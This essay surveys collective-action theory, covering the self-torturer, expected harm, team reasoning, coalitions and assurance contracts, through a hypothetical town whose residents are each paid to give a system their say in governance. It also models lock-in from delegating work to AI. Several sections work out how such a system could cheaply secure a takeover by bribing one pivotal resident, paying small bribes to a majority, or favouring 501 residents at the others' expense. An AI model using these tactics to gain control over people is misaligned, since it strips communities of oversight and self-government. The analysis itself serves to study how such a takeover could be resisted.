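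Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that this can't justify a new theory of rational choice if the puzzle is only a version of the paradox of the heap. In that paradox, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing them all does. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to separate the self-torturer from it. White considers both their solution and the plan-based one incomplete. Portmore (2012), in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, holds that turning the dial may not always be what she ought to do, even if it would always satisfy her preferences best. These writers agree that she should stop but disagree about why.

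*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan 2021) discusses Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, which spreads the same steps over many people. Each of a thousand torturers adds a current too small to feel to each of a thousand victims, who together suffer as much as if each had his own torturer. Arntzenius and McCarthy meant their reply to apply to such puzzles too, and in one respect it does, because someone who counts a small harm as nothing will get the total wrong whether the harm falls on him or on others.

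Solutions to the self-torturer's problem don't apply so easily to the additive town. The self-torturer makes every choice and suffers all the pain, so her own plan can protect her. In the town, a self-interested resident with consistent preferences who counts every dollar correctly still does best to accept, so better reasoning about imperceptible harms would not be enough to make that resident refuse.

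A closer match is a town that votes every year on whether to give up one more minor power for good. The voters might find each step worthwhile even though they would reject the whole series. A rule about which powers the town will never give up would serve the same purpose as her plan, and it would have the same weakness if a later vote could change it.

### Skill and reliance on AI

Two models from 2026 apply similar ideas to AI, describing how using a system can make it harder to stop using it. Neither covers control of a group's decisions, the concern behind the argument that AI could gradually disempower people.

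Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled someone who does the same kind of task again and again and gives some of the tasks to an AI. The person's skill is *s* and the share of tasks delegated is *d*, both between 0 and 1. The AI's skill is *A*, the strength of forgetting is Δ, and κ is how quickly the person adjusts *d*. The rates of change are

*s*′ = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ds*]

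*d*′ = κ*d*(1 − *d*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

In the first equation, skill grows with practice and fades with delegation. In the second, the person delegates more when the AI does better work and less when it does worse.

If *d* stayed fixed, skill would settle at a single level. When *d* can change, the person ends up either highly skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything. The outcome depends on where she starts, and anyone who starts above a certain boundary gets locked in to delegating everything. With the paper's default values, *A* = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the boundary for a person exactly as skilled as the AI is delegating one third of her tasks. If she starts by delegating 30%, she regains her skill and eventually stops delegating, but if she starts at 40%, she eventually delegates everything.

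The boundary is lower for less skilled people, so beginners can get locked in at lower levels of delegation. Better AI lowers the boundary for everyone. It also makes the problem harder to notice, because a person's work can improve at first and only much later become worse than it would have been without AI.

Huang and Vishnoi present this model as qualitative and have not fitted it to human behaviour. They explain how researchers could estimate its quantities from data, and they report that the two extremes also appear in several variations of the model. If people learn from the AI's work, for example, skill at the unskilled extreme is higher, but that extreme doesn't disappear.

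Some of the result comes directly from the assumptions. The person in the model responds only to how well the work is going now, whereas someone who foresaw the loss of skill might practise more. Practice without AI also leads eventually to perfect skill, which the AI never reaches, so delegation is bound to look worse in the long run. If human skill levelled off below the AI's, someone who delegated everything could keep producing better work indefinitely. She would still lose the ability to do it alone, which would make refusing the system later harder even if she were always free to leave.

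### Delegating or checking

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) considers how individual habits add up across many users. The model has five ways of using AI, from treating its answers as material for one's own reasoning to accepting them by default. With experience, people switch between these depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

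Hila then compares two people who can each either check the AI's work when it matters or delegate as much as possible. Each person does best by delegating while the other checks, second best when both check, third best when both delegate, and worst by checking while the other delegates. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, with the same structure as the additive town. Each person does better by delegating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both checked.

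For larger groups, Hila writes the payoff from delegating as

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *n* is the number of people who delegate, *P* is the quality of the results and *C* is the effort involved. The last term, *rn*, is the advantage of doing what others do. Beyond some level of use, quality falls as errors spread and people become worse at noticing them. Lock-in occurs when people who would rather check give in because most others have switched and holding out puts them at a disadvantage. In the formula, delegating keeps becoming more attractive as long as *r* is larger than the fall in *P*/*C* caused by each new user. If *C* is 1, *r* is 1 and *P* is 80 − *n*/2, then going from no users to 100 cuts quality from 80 to 30 but raises the payoff from 80 to 130.

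These are two different explanations of lock-in. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating is best for each person whatever others do, so lock-in requires no pressure from a majority, and confidence that others will keep checking would not prevent it. In the account based on pressure, checking can be best while most others check, just as refusing was best for a monopolist's customers when they expected the other customers to refuse. Confidence that others will keep checking could then be enough to preserve the practice.

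The formula also doesn't establish a collective loss. In the numerical example, each user's payoff rises as more people delegate, so any collective loss must fall on people the example leaves out, such as readers who rely on the unchecked work. Hila ranks the payoffs in the dilemma and argues for that ranking, but doesn't measure them or estimate *P*, *C* or *r*.

Hila also describes outcomes in which lock-in doesn't take hold. A minority of users might keep checking because they value understanding or accuracy, and institutions might require disclosure and audits or penalise careless use. Lock-in could also break down by itself if undetected errors became so common that nobody could tell good work from bad.

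## Philosophical arguments: can one person have reason to refuse?

In the additive town, a resident who cares only about his own money does best to accept, however carefully he reasons. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked whether cases like this refute the view that a rational person does what is best for himself. The view seems to fail by its own standard, because if every resident follows it, each ends up poorer than if none had.

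Parfit concluded that the self-interest theory doesn't fail on its own terms when everyone who follows it ends up worse off, because the theory concerns what one person should do. Each resident who accepts is better off than he would have been by refusing. He ends up poorer only because the others accept too. If the residents were choosing a code of conduct to teach in the town's schools, self-interest would lead them to teach something other than self-interest, but a resident answering an offer is deciding only for himself.

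A lone refusal in this town therefore has to serve some aim besides the refuser's own interests. Parfit argued that aims like benefiting others or discovering truths need not be irrational, even when a person knows that pursuing them will make him worse off. But it is unclear whether one refusal out of 1,001 can benefit anyone else.

### Counting everyone's loss

In the additive town, a resident who gives his neighbours' dollars the same weight as his own should refuse, whatever the others do, because each acceptance costs the residents $3,003 in total and brings in only $1,000. Refusing is still better if he gives their dollars less weight, as long as it is more than about a third of the weight he gives his own.

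People may resist this reasoning because $3 seems too little to matter. Parfit gave the example of a suburb whose residents can drive to work or take the bus. Each driver saves himself some time but might delay a thousand others by two seconds each. Those delays add up to more than half an hour per car, though most people would think a two-second delay too trivial to be wrong. If most people drive, everyone loses a lot of time every day. Parfit thought common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does great harm has harmed somebody in particular. He argued that it needs revising now that one person can slightly affect thousands.

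A small loss of influence might even be imperceptible. Parfit imagined a thousand people, each with a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men lying thirsty in a desert. If the people pool their water in a cart, each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. Everyone with water should clearly still contribute.

In the threshold town, a resident's acceptance may do no harm, but it has a small chance of doing great harm. Parfit defended counting such chances in a short letter, *Correspondence* (1981), against philosophers who thought that utilitarians should ignore them. He used an estimate that a voter has a one-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The country then had about 200 million people, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is twice the average benefit of that candidate's victory to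 one American. An altruist should therefore vote if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. Parfit compared the voter to a nuclear engineer, who might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person but not the same chance of killing a million.

A takeover of the threshold town costs its residents a combined $3,003,000 a year. An altruist who counts that whole loss should refuse if his chance of being pivotal is above 1,000/3,003,000, or 1 in 3,003. A self-interested resident needs a chance above 1 in 3.

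| What he believes about the other 1,000 | Chance of being pivotal | His own expected loss from accepting | The town's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepts with probability 50% | 2.5% | $76 | about $76,000 |
| Every number of acceptances is equally likely | 0.1% | $3 | $3,000 |
| Each accepts with probability 45% | 0.017% | $0.50 | about $500 |
| Each accepts with probability 60% | 3 in 100 billion | almost nothing | about a hundredth of a cent |

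The benefit is $1,000 in every row, so the self-interested resident always accepts. The altruist refuses in the first two rows and accepts in the rest. If the altruist knows the probability that each other resident will accept, he should refuse only if that probability is between about 45.4% and 54.6%.

That range is narrow because the resident knows exactly where the threshold is. Suppose he knows only that control will pass somewhere between the 401st and the 600th acceptance, with every number equally likely. If he thinks each of the others has a 57% chance of accepting, his chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 200. The town's expected loss from his acceptance is then about $14,600, so he should refuse. If he knew the threshold was 501, the expected loss would be about $4.

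### When the result seems settled

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that expected harm can explain what is wrong with individual acts in all cases of this kind. His main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases make no difference, but if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer had any one shopper not bought a chicken. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of being in that position. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore that the butcher orders one more, the same as if he reordered them one at a time.

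Kagan allowed an exception. If reliable informants tell the shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today, he knows that his purchase, the 67th, won't change the order. Kagan accepted that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can't object to an act that certainly has no bad effects.

This exception matters more in the threshold town than at the butcher's. The butcher reaches a new threshold every 25 chickens, so a shopper who knows roughly how many were sold that day still can't tell whether he is close to one. The town has only one threshold, so someone who knows roughly how many people will accept may be able to tell that the total won't be close to it.

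Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives an example much closer to the town. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would cause 5,000 extra shirts. But a customer who knows the sales history should think the chance of making a difference is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers. Even a small buffer can make one purchase irrelevant, as long as people can rely on it being there.

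Budolfson also imagines factory farmers who deliberately produce and waste more animals so that no single customer can affect the number. This extra cruelty would make each purchase harmless. A system could similarly ensure that no single refusal changes the outcome by collecting 700 acceptances when it needs only 501. If the residents expected this, the effects of refusing would give none of them a reason to refuse, however much they cared about one another.

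Budolfson's objection is sound for the threshold town, but it depends on good evidence about both the threshold and how many residents are likely to accept. Richard's customer has years of sales figures, while residents facing an offer for the first time might have nothing comparable. If so, Kagan's argument gives them a reason to refuse. The objection doesn't apply to the additive town because it has no buffer.

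The philosopher Julia Nefsky has also been sceptical of appeals to small chances, and the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes her use of Budolfson's point about buffers. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, she argues that the expected-value approach gives people either no obligation to limit their emissions or an implausibly strict one. The results for the town are similar. In the table, an altruist's duty disappears when the probability that others accept rises from 50% to 60%, while in the additive town he must always refuse, even if everyone else accepts.

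Her alternative is that an act can help without making a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from superfluous ones. Roughly, she holds that an act can help if the outcome might still not happen because too few people act that way. Suppose a resident thinks a campaign against the offer will either succeed, leaving about 300 acceptances, or collapse, leaving about 700. His choice almost certainly won't decide the result, so an altruist who looks only at expected harm should accept. But the town might still lose its say because too few people refuse, so on Nefsky's account his refusal can help to prevent that.

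In *What is the point of helping?*, James Fanciullo objects that if people have a reason to act in such cases, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies. It is hard to see what the refusal achieves for the town if the outcome would be the same without it. Nefsky's account captures how people think about joining a campaign, but it doesn't by itself show that helping in this sense is worth $1,000.

In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell accepts that one person may go along when the others are certain to cause the harm anyway. He writes that the fault then lies with the others, and that a moral theory has a problem only if people who successfully follow it cause the harm together. This can still happen in the threshold town. Suppose all 1,001 residents are perfect altruists, and each is sure that the others will accept. Each then correctly reasons that refusing would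 cost $1,000 and save nothing, so they all accept and lose a say that they all wanted to keep.

A person might also refuse for reasons unrelated to the result. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job. Williams thought that a theory on which George should obviously accept gives too little weight to the connection between a person's actions and his convictions. Similarly, a resident who regards the $1,000 as payment for something he shouldn't sell may rationally refuse it and so take no part in the takeover, even though refusing does nothing to stop it.

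### What his choice reveals about others

So far, each resident has treated the others' choices as unaffected by his own. His choice can't influence theirs if they all answer privately, but it might still be evidence of what they will do. If many of them think as he does, his own refusal would give him reason to expect that they will refuse too.

Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence should affect a decision. In *evidential decision theory*, the best act is the one you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, given everything that choice indicates. In *causal decision theory*, only an act's effects count. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that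 you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. An evidential reasoner takes only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always get the million. A causal reasoner takes both, because his choice can't change what is in the closed box and taking both gets him an extra $1,000 either way.

In the additive town, suppose that a resident expects *a* of the others to accept if he accepts, and *r* of them if he refuses. Accepting is worth 1,000 − 3(1 + *a*) dollars to him, and refusing is worth −3*r*. A self-interested evidential reasoner should therefore refuse if

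*a* − *r* > 997/3

which is about 332. This is true if a third of the 1,000 others are sure to choose as he does and his choice reveals nothing about the rest. It is also true if he thinks that each of the others is 70% likely to accept if he does but only 35% likely if he doesn't. It isn't enough for him to be a typical resident. If he expects 900 acceptances whatever he does, his own choice tells him nothing new, and he should accept.

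In the threshold town, suppose that 333 others are sure to choose as he does, and that each of the remaining 667 has a 50% chance of accepting. If he accepts, he should expect about 667 acceptances and a takeover. If he refuses, he should expect about 333 acceptances and no takeover. So he refuses, even though his chance of causing the takeover is negligible.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known argument of this kind in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He held that if everyone in a symmetrical situation is perfectly rational, and knows that the others are too, they will all reach the same answer. Each can therefore ignore outcomes where people choose differently, and should pick the best shared answer. He called this *superrationality*, and in the additive town it leads everyone to refuse.

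In the threshold town, superrational residents could do better than that by choosing at random. If each accepted with a probability of about 45.4%, the chance of a takeover would be about 1 in 600, and each resident would gain about $449 a year on average. Each resident's chance of being pivotal would then be 1 in 3,003, which is also the chance at which an altruist is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

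Hofstadter tried out his idea on twenty friends he had chosen for their intelligence. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairing with each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors would get $1 each. If a defector was paired with a cooperator, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Although they all faced the same problem, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, but they would have earned $57 each if they had all cooperated.

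Causal theorists object to the principle itself. Suppose smoking didn't cause cancer, but a gene caused both cancer and a desire to smoke. Giving up smoking would be good news about a person's genes, but it wouldn't protect him. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed such behaviour as managing the news. Likewise, one person's answer in the additive town doesn't change the others' answers, so accepting is still the dominant choice.

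Evidential reasoners can reply that a town full of people like them would be richer. Parfit discussed a similar claim by people who cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas. He answered, on behalf of the self-interested, that cooperators are better off because each is lucky to live among people who do what is worse for themselves, and that each would still gain by defecting. This shows that the group's wealth can't settle a dispute about what one member should do, though it doesn't prove that causal decision theory is right.

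The evidential argument also has a practical weakness. A resident's choice is evidence about people who decide the way he does. If he refuses because he has worked through an argument about correlated choices, his refusal is mainly evidence about others who have worked through it too. He needs about 333 of them in a town of 1,001, but most of his neighbours have probably considered only the $1,000.

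### Reasoning as a team

In *team reasoning*, a person asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" They look for the combination of choices that would be best for the group and then do their part in it. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed separate versions of the theory, and the philosopher Natalie Gold later worked on it with Sugden.

The usual argument for the theory uses a game called Hi-Lo. Two people each choose High or Low without talking. If both choose High they get $10 each, if both choose Low they get $5 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Almost everyone thinks High is obviously right. But on the standard theory, High is best only for someone who expects the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position, so both choosing Low is also an equilibrium. A team reasoner chooses High because it is better for the pair. The altruists in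 the threshold town who all accepted had a similar problem. Team reasoning would lead them away from universal acceptance, since even the simple plan in which everyone refuses is better for them.

Team reasoning also supports refusal in the additive town, but following it is more demanding there than in Hi-Lo. Someone who does his part in Hi-Lo also does well for himself if the other person does the same, while a resident who refuses gives up $997 however many others refuse.

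Team reasoning is harder to apply when only some people use it. Suppose that 100 residents of the additive town reason as a team and the other 901 accept. If the 100 refuse, each of them loses $2,703 a year, and if they accept, each loses $2,003. Refusing therefore costs each of them $700 a year but saves the town as a whole $200,300. Whether they should refuse depends on whom they mean by "we". If they mean all 1,001 residents, they should refuse. If they mean only the 100 who reason this way, they should accept, because refusing makes a team's members better off only if there are at least 334 of them.

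Bacharach dealt with such cases by having team reasoners allow for the chance that others won't take part. In the threshold town, if each resident is a team reasoner with probability 60% and everyone else will accept, a team plan to refuse would lead about 600 people to refuse, and the town would almost certainly keep its say. If the probability is only 40%, the takeover will go ahead even if the team refuses, so the team's best plan is to take the money. Sugden puts more weight on assurance. He holds that a member has reason to do his part only if he can be confident that enough others will do theirs.

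Bacharach also thought that whether someone sees a problem as "ours" or "mine" depends on psychology, and that rationality doesn't require either view. If so, team reasoning explains how a person who already identifies with the town can rationally refuse, but it gives no reason to refuse to a neighbour who doesn't identify with the town.

### Do free acceptances justify the result?

If the takeover happens, its defenders can say that every acceptance was voluntary. Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the most influential argument of this type. He asks readers to start with whatever distribution of money they consider just. A million fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who receives $250,000. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and people who stayed home still have what they had. Nozick concludes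 that the new distribution must also be just, though far more unequal.

The argument depends on the claim about people who stayed at home, which does not hold for the town. A resident who refuses in the threshold version still loses his say if 501 others accept. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar objection to the original example in 1977. He argued that one reason to limit how much anyone can own is that great wealth gives its owner power over others, including people who never dealt with him. He added that fans who think only about the game might not have agreed to the payment if they had considered the society it could lead to.

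Nozick could answer that nobody has a right to have other people refuse. If each resident is entitled only to his own vote, a refuser keeps what is his and loses only the advantage of living among people who kept their votes. This answer works only if votes can be given away like money, and the Chamberlain example doesn't show that they can. A fan who pays to watch Chamberlain gives up only his own 25 cents, but a voter who gives up his vote also gives up a share of control over his neighbours.

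Nozick put a limit on what people may accumulate. He thought nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, or buy up all the drinkable water one purchase at a time. So he didn't believe that every series of voluntary sales leads to a just result. But his limit protects people only from becoming worse off than they would be if nobody owned such things. A town that loses its say under a competent system would probably not be worse off in that sense, so the limit would not protect it.

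In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977), John Rawls argued that many individually fair transactions can together gradually destroy the conditions that made them fair. People can bargain fairly only if none of them is too much weaker than the others, and the accumulated results of their bargains can leave some people too weak. Rawls did not conclude that individuals should refuse fair bargains, because they usually can't foresee the combined effect, and rules requiring them to account for it would be too complicated to follow. He wanted institutions, such as inheritance taxes, to keep correcting for these effects while people get on with their lives.

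Cohen and Rawls give good reasons to deny that 1,001 people freely accepting a takeover makes it fair, but their arguments don't give any one resident a reason to refuse. On Rawls's view, the town should have had a rule, before the offer came, against trading away its say in collective decisions.

### Is it a loss to be governed well?

All of this assumes that the residents lose something when the system takes over. If the system runs the town at least as well as they did, with clean streets and fair courts, some philosophers would say that the residents have lost nothing important.

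In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), Richard Arneson defends an instrumental view of democracy, which holds that only its results can justify it. A vote is a small amount of power over other people, and Arneson denies that anyone has a basic right to such power. He thinks people should have it only if giving it to them leads to better lives and better protection of everyone's rights than the alternatives would. Nozick raised a related doubt with his story of a slave who comes to be ruled by the collective vote of 10,000 people. Eventually they let him vote too, though his vote matters only when theirs are tied. Nozick asked at what point the man had stopped being a slave.

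Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the main opposing view. It defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in his life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master has an easier life than a slave with a cruel one, but he still depends on his master's goodwill and has reason to flatter him and watch his moods. By this definition, the residents would be in the same position under a benevolent system, and they would lose their freedom when it took over, even before it made any decisions.

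In his later work, Pettit argues that people are free under a government if they share control of it equally and can effectively contest what it does. A voter in a town of 1,001 can have that kind of control without ever breaking a tie, which answers part of Nozick's doubt. Critics reply that the other residents could always band together against the voter, who was therefore never free by Pettit's definition. Pettit's defenders answer that people who could organise but haven't are not yet a power that anyone has to live under. That distinction is reasonable, but 501 neighbours who already meet and vote together are closer to being such a power than 501 strangers.

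The two sides disagree less about ordinary cases than their theories suggest. An instrumentalist can agree that a system that governs well today may govern badly later, and that people who can't dismiss it have given up valuable protection. The value of that protection depends on how likely bad government is and how bad it would be. The two views conflict only if good government is guaranteed. Arneson would then see no remaining loss, while Pettit would want to know who controls the guarantee.

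This dispute affects how much a say is worth, but not a resident's chance of being pivotal. If Pettit is right, the loss may be much greater than $3,000, but it would have to be many times greater before a self-interested resident should refuse. The answer matters more to an altruist because he multiplies the loss by 1,001. If Arneson is right and the system would govern better than the town, the altruist should welcome the takeover even without the $1,000. He should still hesitate if the takeover can't be undone, because a town that can still dismiss a good system can have both good government and protection against bad government.

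## Models of resistance: coalitions, conditional promises and demands

A resident who would lose by refusing alone may still gain by refusing with others, if they can rely on one another. Suppose the town's residents care only about their own money but can talk for as long as they like before answering the system. No court will enforce their agreements, so an agreement to refuse is useful only if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member prefers to keep it as long as the others do.

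### Agreements that nobody enforces

An agreement with that property can still fail if several members gain by breaking it together. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann defined a *strong equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their choices while everyone else's stay the same. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that this requirement is often too strong, because a coalition's plan to break an agreement can disqualify it even if the coalition's own members would then abandon the plan.

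Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker test. A *coalition-proof equilibrium* has to withstand only credible departures by coalitions. A departure is credible if no smaller group within the coalition would gain by a further departure that is itself credible.

In the additive town, as with the team reasoners, a group gains by refusing together only if it has at least 334 members. Each member gains $2 in a group of 334 and $800 in a group of 600. Universal acceptance is therefore not a strong equilibrium, but it is coalition-proof, because any member of such a group would gain $997 by going back to accepting. Talking helps the additive town only if someone can enforce the result.

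The threshold town is in a much better position. If everyone is about to accept, 501 residents can agree to refuse, which leaves each of them with $0 instead of −$2,000. A member who broke the agreement would bring about the takeover and return to −$2,000, so the agreement is credible and universal acceptance isn't coalition-proof. Exactly 501 refusing and 500 accepting is even a strong equilibrium, because the 500 already have the best result available and any change by the 501 would leave those 501 worse off.

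This works because every member of the 501 is pivotal. In a coalition of 600 nobody is pivotal, so each member can gain $1,000 by accepting, and 99 of them can do so without the town losing anything. If members can see one another's choices, the coalition should shrink to 501 and stop there. If they can't, it may well shrink further.

### Buying one member

An exact coalition has no room for mistakes. At the 1% error rate considered earlier, it would almost certainly fail.

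Bribing one member is also enough to break the coalition. The system can pay him just over $3,000, which is just over $2,000 more than the $1,000 it offers everybody. He then becomes the 501st person to accept, and the other 500 refusers are no longer pivotal, so they accept the ordinary offer.

A system that plans ahead may not need to make even one large payment. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) looked for the cheapest bribes that are certain to get a proposal through a committee. They found that the buyer does best by publicly offering small bribes to a large majority of members, each of whom accepts because he expects the proposal to pass anyway. Larger committees are cheaper to capture. Requiring a larger majority to pass the proposal makes capture more expensive if the members differ from one another.

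### Fines and pooled payments

Now suppose that the residents can fine members who break the agreement. In the additive town the fine has to be more than $997 a year. In the threshold town it has to be more than

1,000 − 3,000*p*

dollars, where *p* is the member's chance of being pivotal. An exact coalition whose members trust one another completely needs no fine, because *p* is 1. If *p* is 10%, the fine must be above $700, and in a coalition with plenty of spare members it must be above $1,000.

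A fine of $1,001 would let the coalition be large enough to survive mistakes. With 520 members and a 1% error rate, it should expect about five accidental acceptances and could survive 19. But the system could then raise its offer by $2 and tempt everyone again. A fixed fine has to exceed the largest offer the system might make, so it is safer to take away whatever the system pays.

The residents could do this by agreeing to pool all the payments and share them equally. A resident who accepts would then keep about $1 of the $1,000 he collects. In the additive town, accepting would still cost him $3, so refusing becomes the dominant choice. In the threshold town, he should refuse if his chance of being pivotal is above 1 in 3,003, the same threshold as for an altruist. Pooling divides a selfish resident's gain from accepting by 1,001, which has the same effect on his choice as counting everyone's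 loss.

Pooling would also address a complaint that the 501 refusers are bound to have. They get nothing for preserving everyone's say, while the other 500 collect $1,000 each, so every resident has a reason to let others form the coalition. If the 500 shared their money with everyone, each resident would get about $499.50. But the system would presumably stop paying $500,000 a year if it got no control in return.

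These schemes need someone who can see who has accepted and collect from them. A deposit that members forfeit would make collection easier. Pooling works best for money and would be much harder with a benefit like saved time or convenience.

### Promises that bind only if others make them

An *assurance contract* is a promise that binds only if enough others make it too. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that must build a dike six feet high before a river floods. A person might stay at home because he expects too few others to help, so his work would be wasted, or because he expects enough others to help without him. The mayor can remove the first worry by announcing that work will start only if enough people turn up. If he says that work will start only if *everyone* turns up, he also removes the temptation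 to free ride.

Everyone turning up is then an equilibrium, but so is nobody turning up, because one person's arrival would make no difference. With 25 people, this game has over 33 million equilibria, and the dike gets built in only one of them.

Tabarrok's solution is a contract in which a sponsor pays the signers if too few people sign. If at least *K* people sign, each signer pays a price *S* and the sponsor provides a good worth *V* to each person. If fewer than *K* sign, the sponsor pays each signer a bonus *F*.

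In the threshold town, the good is keeping the town's say, so *V* is $3,000. The price is the $1,000 a signer gives up by refusing the system's offer. Suppose the bonus is $10 and everyone accepts the offer if the contract fails. The table shows a resident's gain compared with a takeover with no contract.

| | Fewer than *K* sign | *K* or more sign |
|---|---|---|
| He signs | *F* = $10 | *V* − *S* = $2,000 |
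| He doesn't sign | $0 | *V* = $3,000 |

If *K* is 1,001, a resident who doesn't sign makes the contract fail and gets $0. Signing gets him $2,000 if all the others have signed and $10 if they haven't. Signing is therefore a dominant choice, and he no longer has to guess what his neighbours will do.

If *K* is 501, signing isn't dominant, because a resident who knows that 501 others are signing gets $3,000 by staying out. Tabarrok shows that the contract still succeeds in every equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, since people who expected it to fail would sign to collect the bonus. But exactly 501 residents sign, and the town again has to work out which ones. Signing is also dominant for any *K* if the sponsor can exclude people who didn't sign, as the owner of a bridge can, but a town can't easily govern itself for only some of its residents.

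Tabarrok assumes that the contract is enforceable, and the town would need an enforceable contract too. Once all 1,001 residents have signed, there are 500 more refusals than the town needs, and every signer would like to be the one who accepts while the others refuse.

A more serious problem is that the system profits if the contract fails, whereas nobody in Tabarrok's model does. When *K* is 1,001, the system can pay one resident just over $3,000 not to sign, the same price that breaks an exact coalition. Lowering *K* doesn't help by itself, because only *K* people then sign and each of them is pivotal. The contract solves the problem of what residents expect from one another, but it leaves them about as exposed to bribery as before.

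### Who would pay for the bonus

Tabarrok's sponsor is an entrepreneur who hopes to make a profit. In the town, a sponsor could charge each signer almost $2,000 if the contract succeeded, and signing would still be the dominant strategy. Tabarrok expects competition between sponsors to push the price down to the cost. With a $10 bonus, a sponsor could lose at most $10,000 in bonuses, which would happen if 1,000 residents signed and one didn't.

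In theory the sponsor never pays the bonus, because the contract never fails. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* puts the actual failure rate at about 33%. If the town's contract failed at that rate, a fee of about $5 from each signer would cover the bonuses. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that bonuses have worked in laboratory tests.

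This assumes that every resident values his say at more than the price. Suppose instead that each resident values his say at anywhere from $0 to $3,000, with every amount equally likely, and that only he knows the amount. A contract that everyone must sign then has almost no chance, because about a third of the residents would rather have the $1,000. Tabarrok claimed that with values spread evenly from zero, a sponsor's expected profit would still grow in proportion to the number of people. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* finds that expected profit grows only with the square root of that number. The post is right because Tabarrok's own formula multiplies the money at stake by the chance that exactly *K* people sign, and that chance shrinks as the group grows.

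In the town, this limit means that signers would together contribute at most about $19,000 on average, counting the payments they give up and subtracting any bonuses they receive. If the contract succeeds, at least 501 people give up $1,000 each, or $501,000 in total, so without outside money it could succeed no more than about 4% of the time.

One commenter on the post, who co-authored a paper on the mechanism, concluded that it still needs a benefactor. In the town, the benefactor could be a wealthy resident with an unusually large stake in self-government or a competitor that the system would shut out, and either might have other aims.

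### A ruler who favours some citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studied how citizens can make a ruler respect their rights. A ruler in his model needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both challenge him, he falls, but if only one does, its challenge fails and leaves it worse off than if it had done nothing. He can therefore take from one group and share the proceeds with the other.

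For example, suppose that the ruler takes $300 from group A and gives $100 of it to group B, and that a challenge costs each group $50. If B helps A, it spends $50 and gives up $100. B has no reason to do this if the ruler will always favour B. But if each group is equally likely to be next year's victim, an average year under this ruler costs a group $100. If B's failure to help would end their mutual defence for good, B should help as long as

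100δ/(1 − δ) > 150

which means a discount factor δ above 0.6. A ruler who can convince B that it will never be the victim is therefore much safer than one who can't.

Even patient groups have to agree on which acts they will resist. Weingast treats this as a coordination problem that citizens with different interests are unlikely to solve without a central device, such as a constitution or a pact between elites. His main case is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had supported the Crown while it moved against the Whigs, but joined the Whigs after James II turned on the Tories too. The settlement that followed gave both parties a common list of acts to resist.

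A system could use the same strategy in the town. It could promise 501 residents $3,100 a year each and, after taking control, charge the other 500 residents $3,200 each to pay for it. The 501 would be $100 a year better off than before the offer, and the 500 would be $6,200 worse off. No agreement to refuse could hold, because a majority would prefer the takeover. The majority's best reason to resist is that the system would no longer need them after the takeover and could stop paying.

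### Voting on the takeover separately

So far, resisting has meant giving up the benefit. In 1985, the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk proposed a way around this for company takeovers. A bidder often offers to buy a company's shares directly from the shareholders, who *tender* their shares if they accept. Suppose the shareholders all think a share is worth $100 if the company stays independent. A bidder offers $90, and any shares it doesn't buy will be worth only $70 once it is in control. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed will tender, since $90 is better than $70, so the company may be sold for less than any of its shareholders thinks it is worth.

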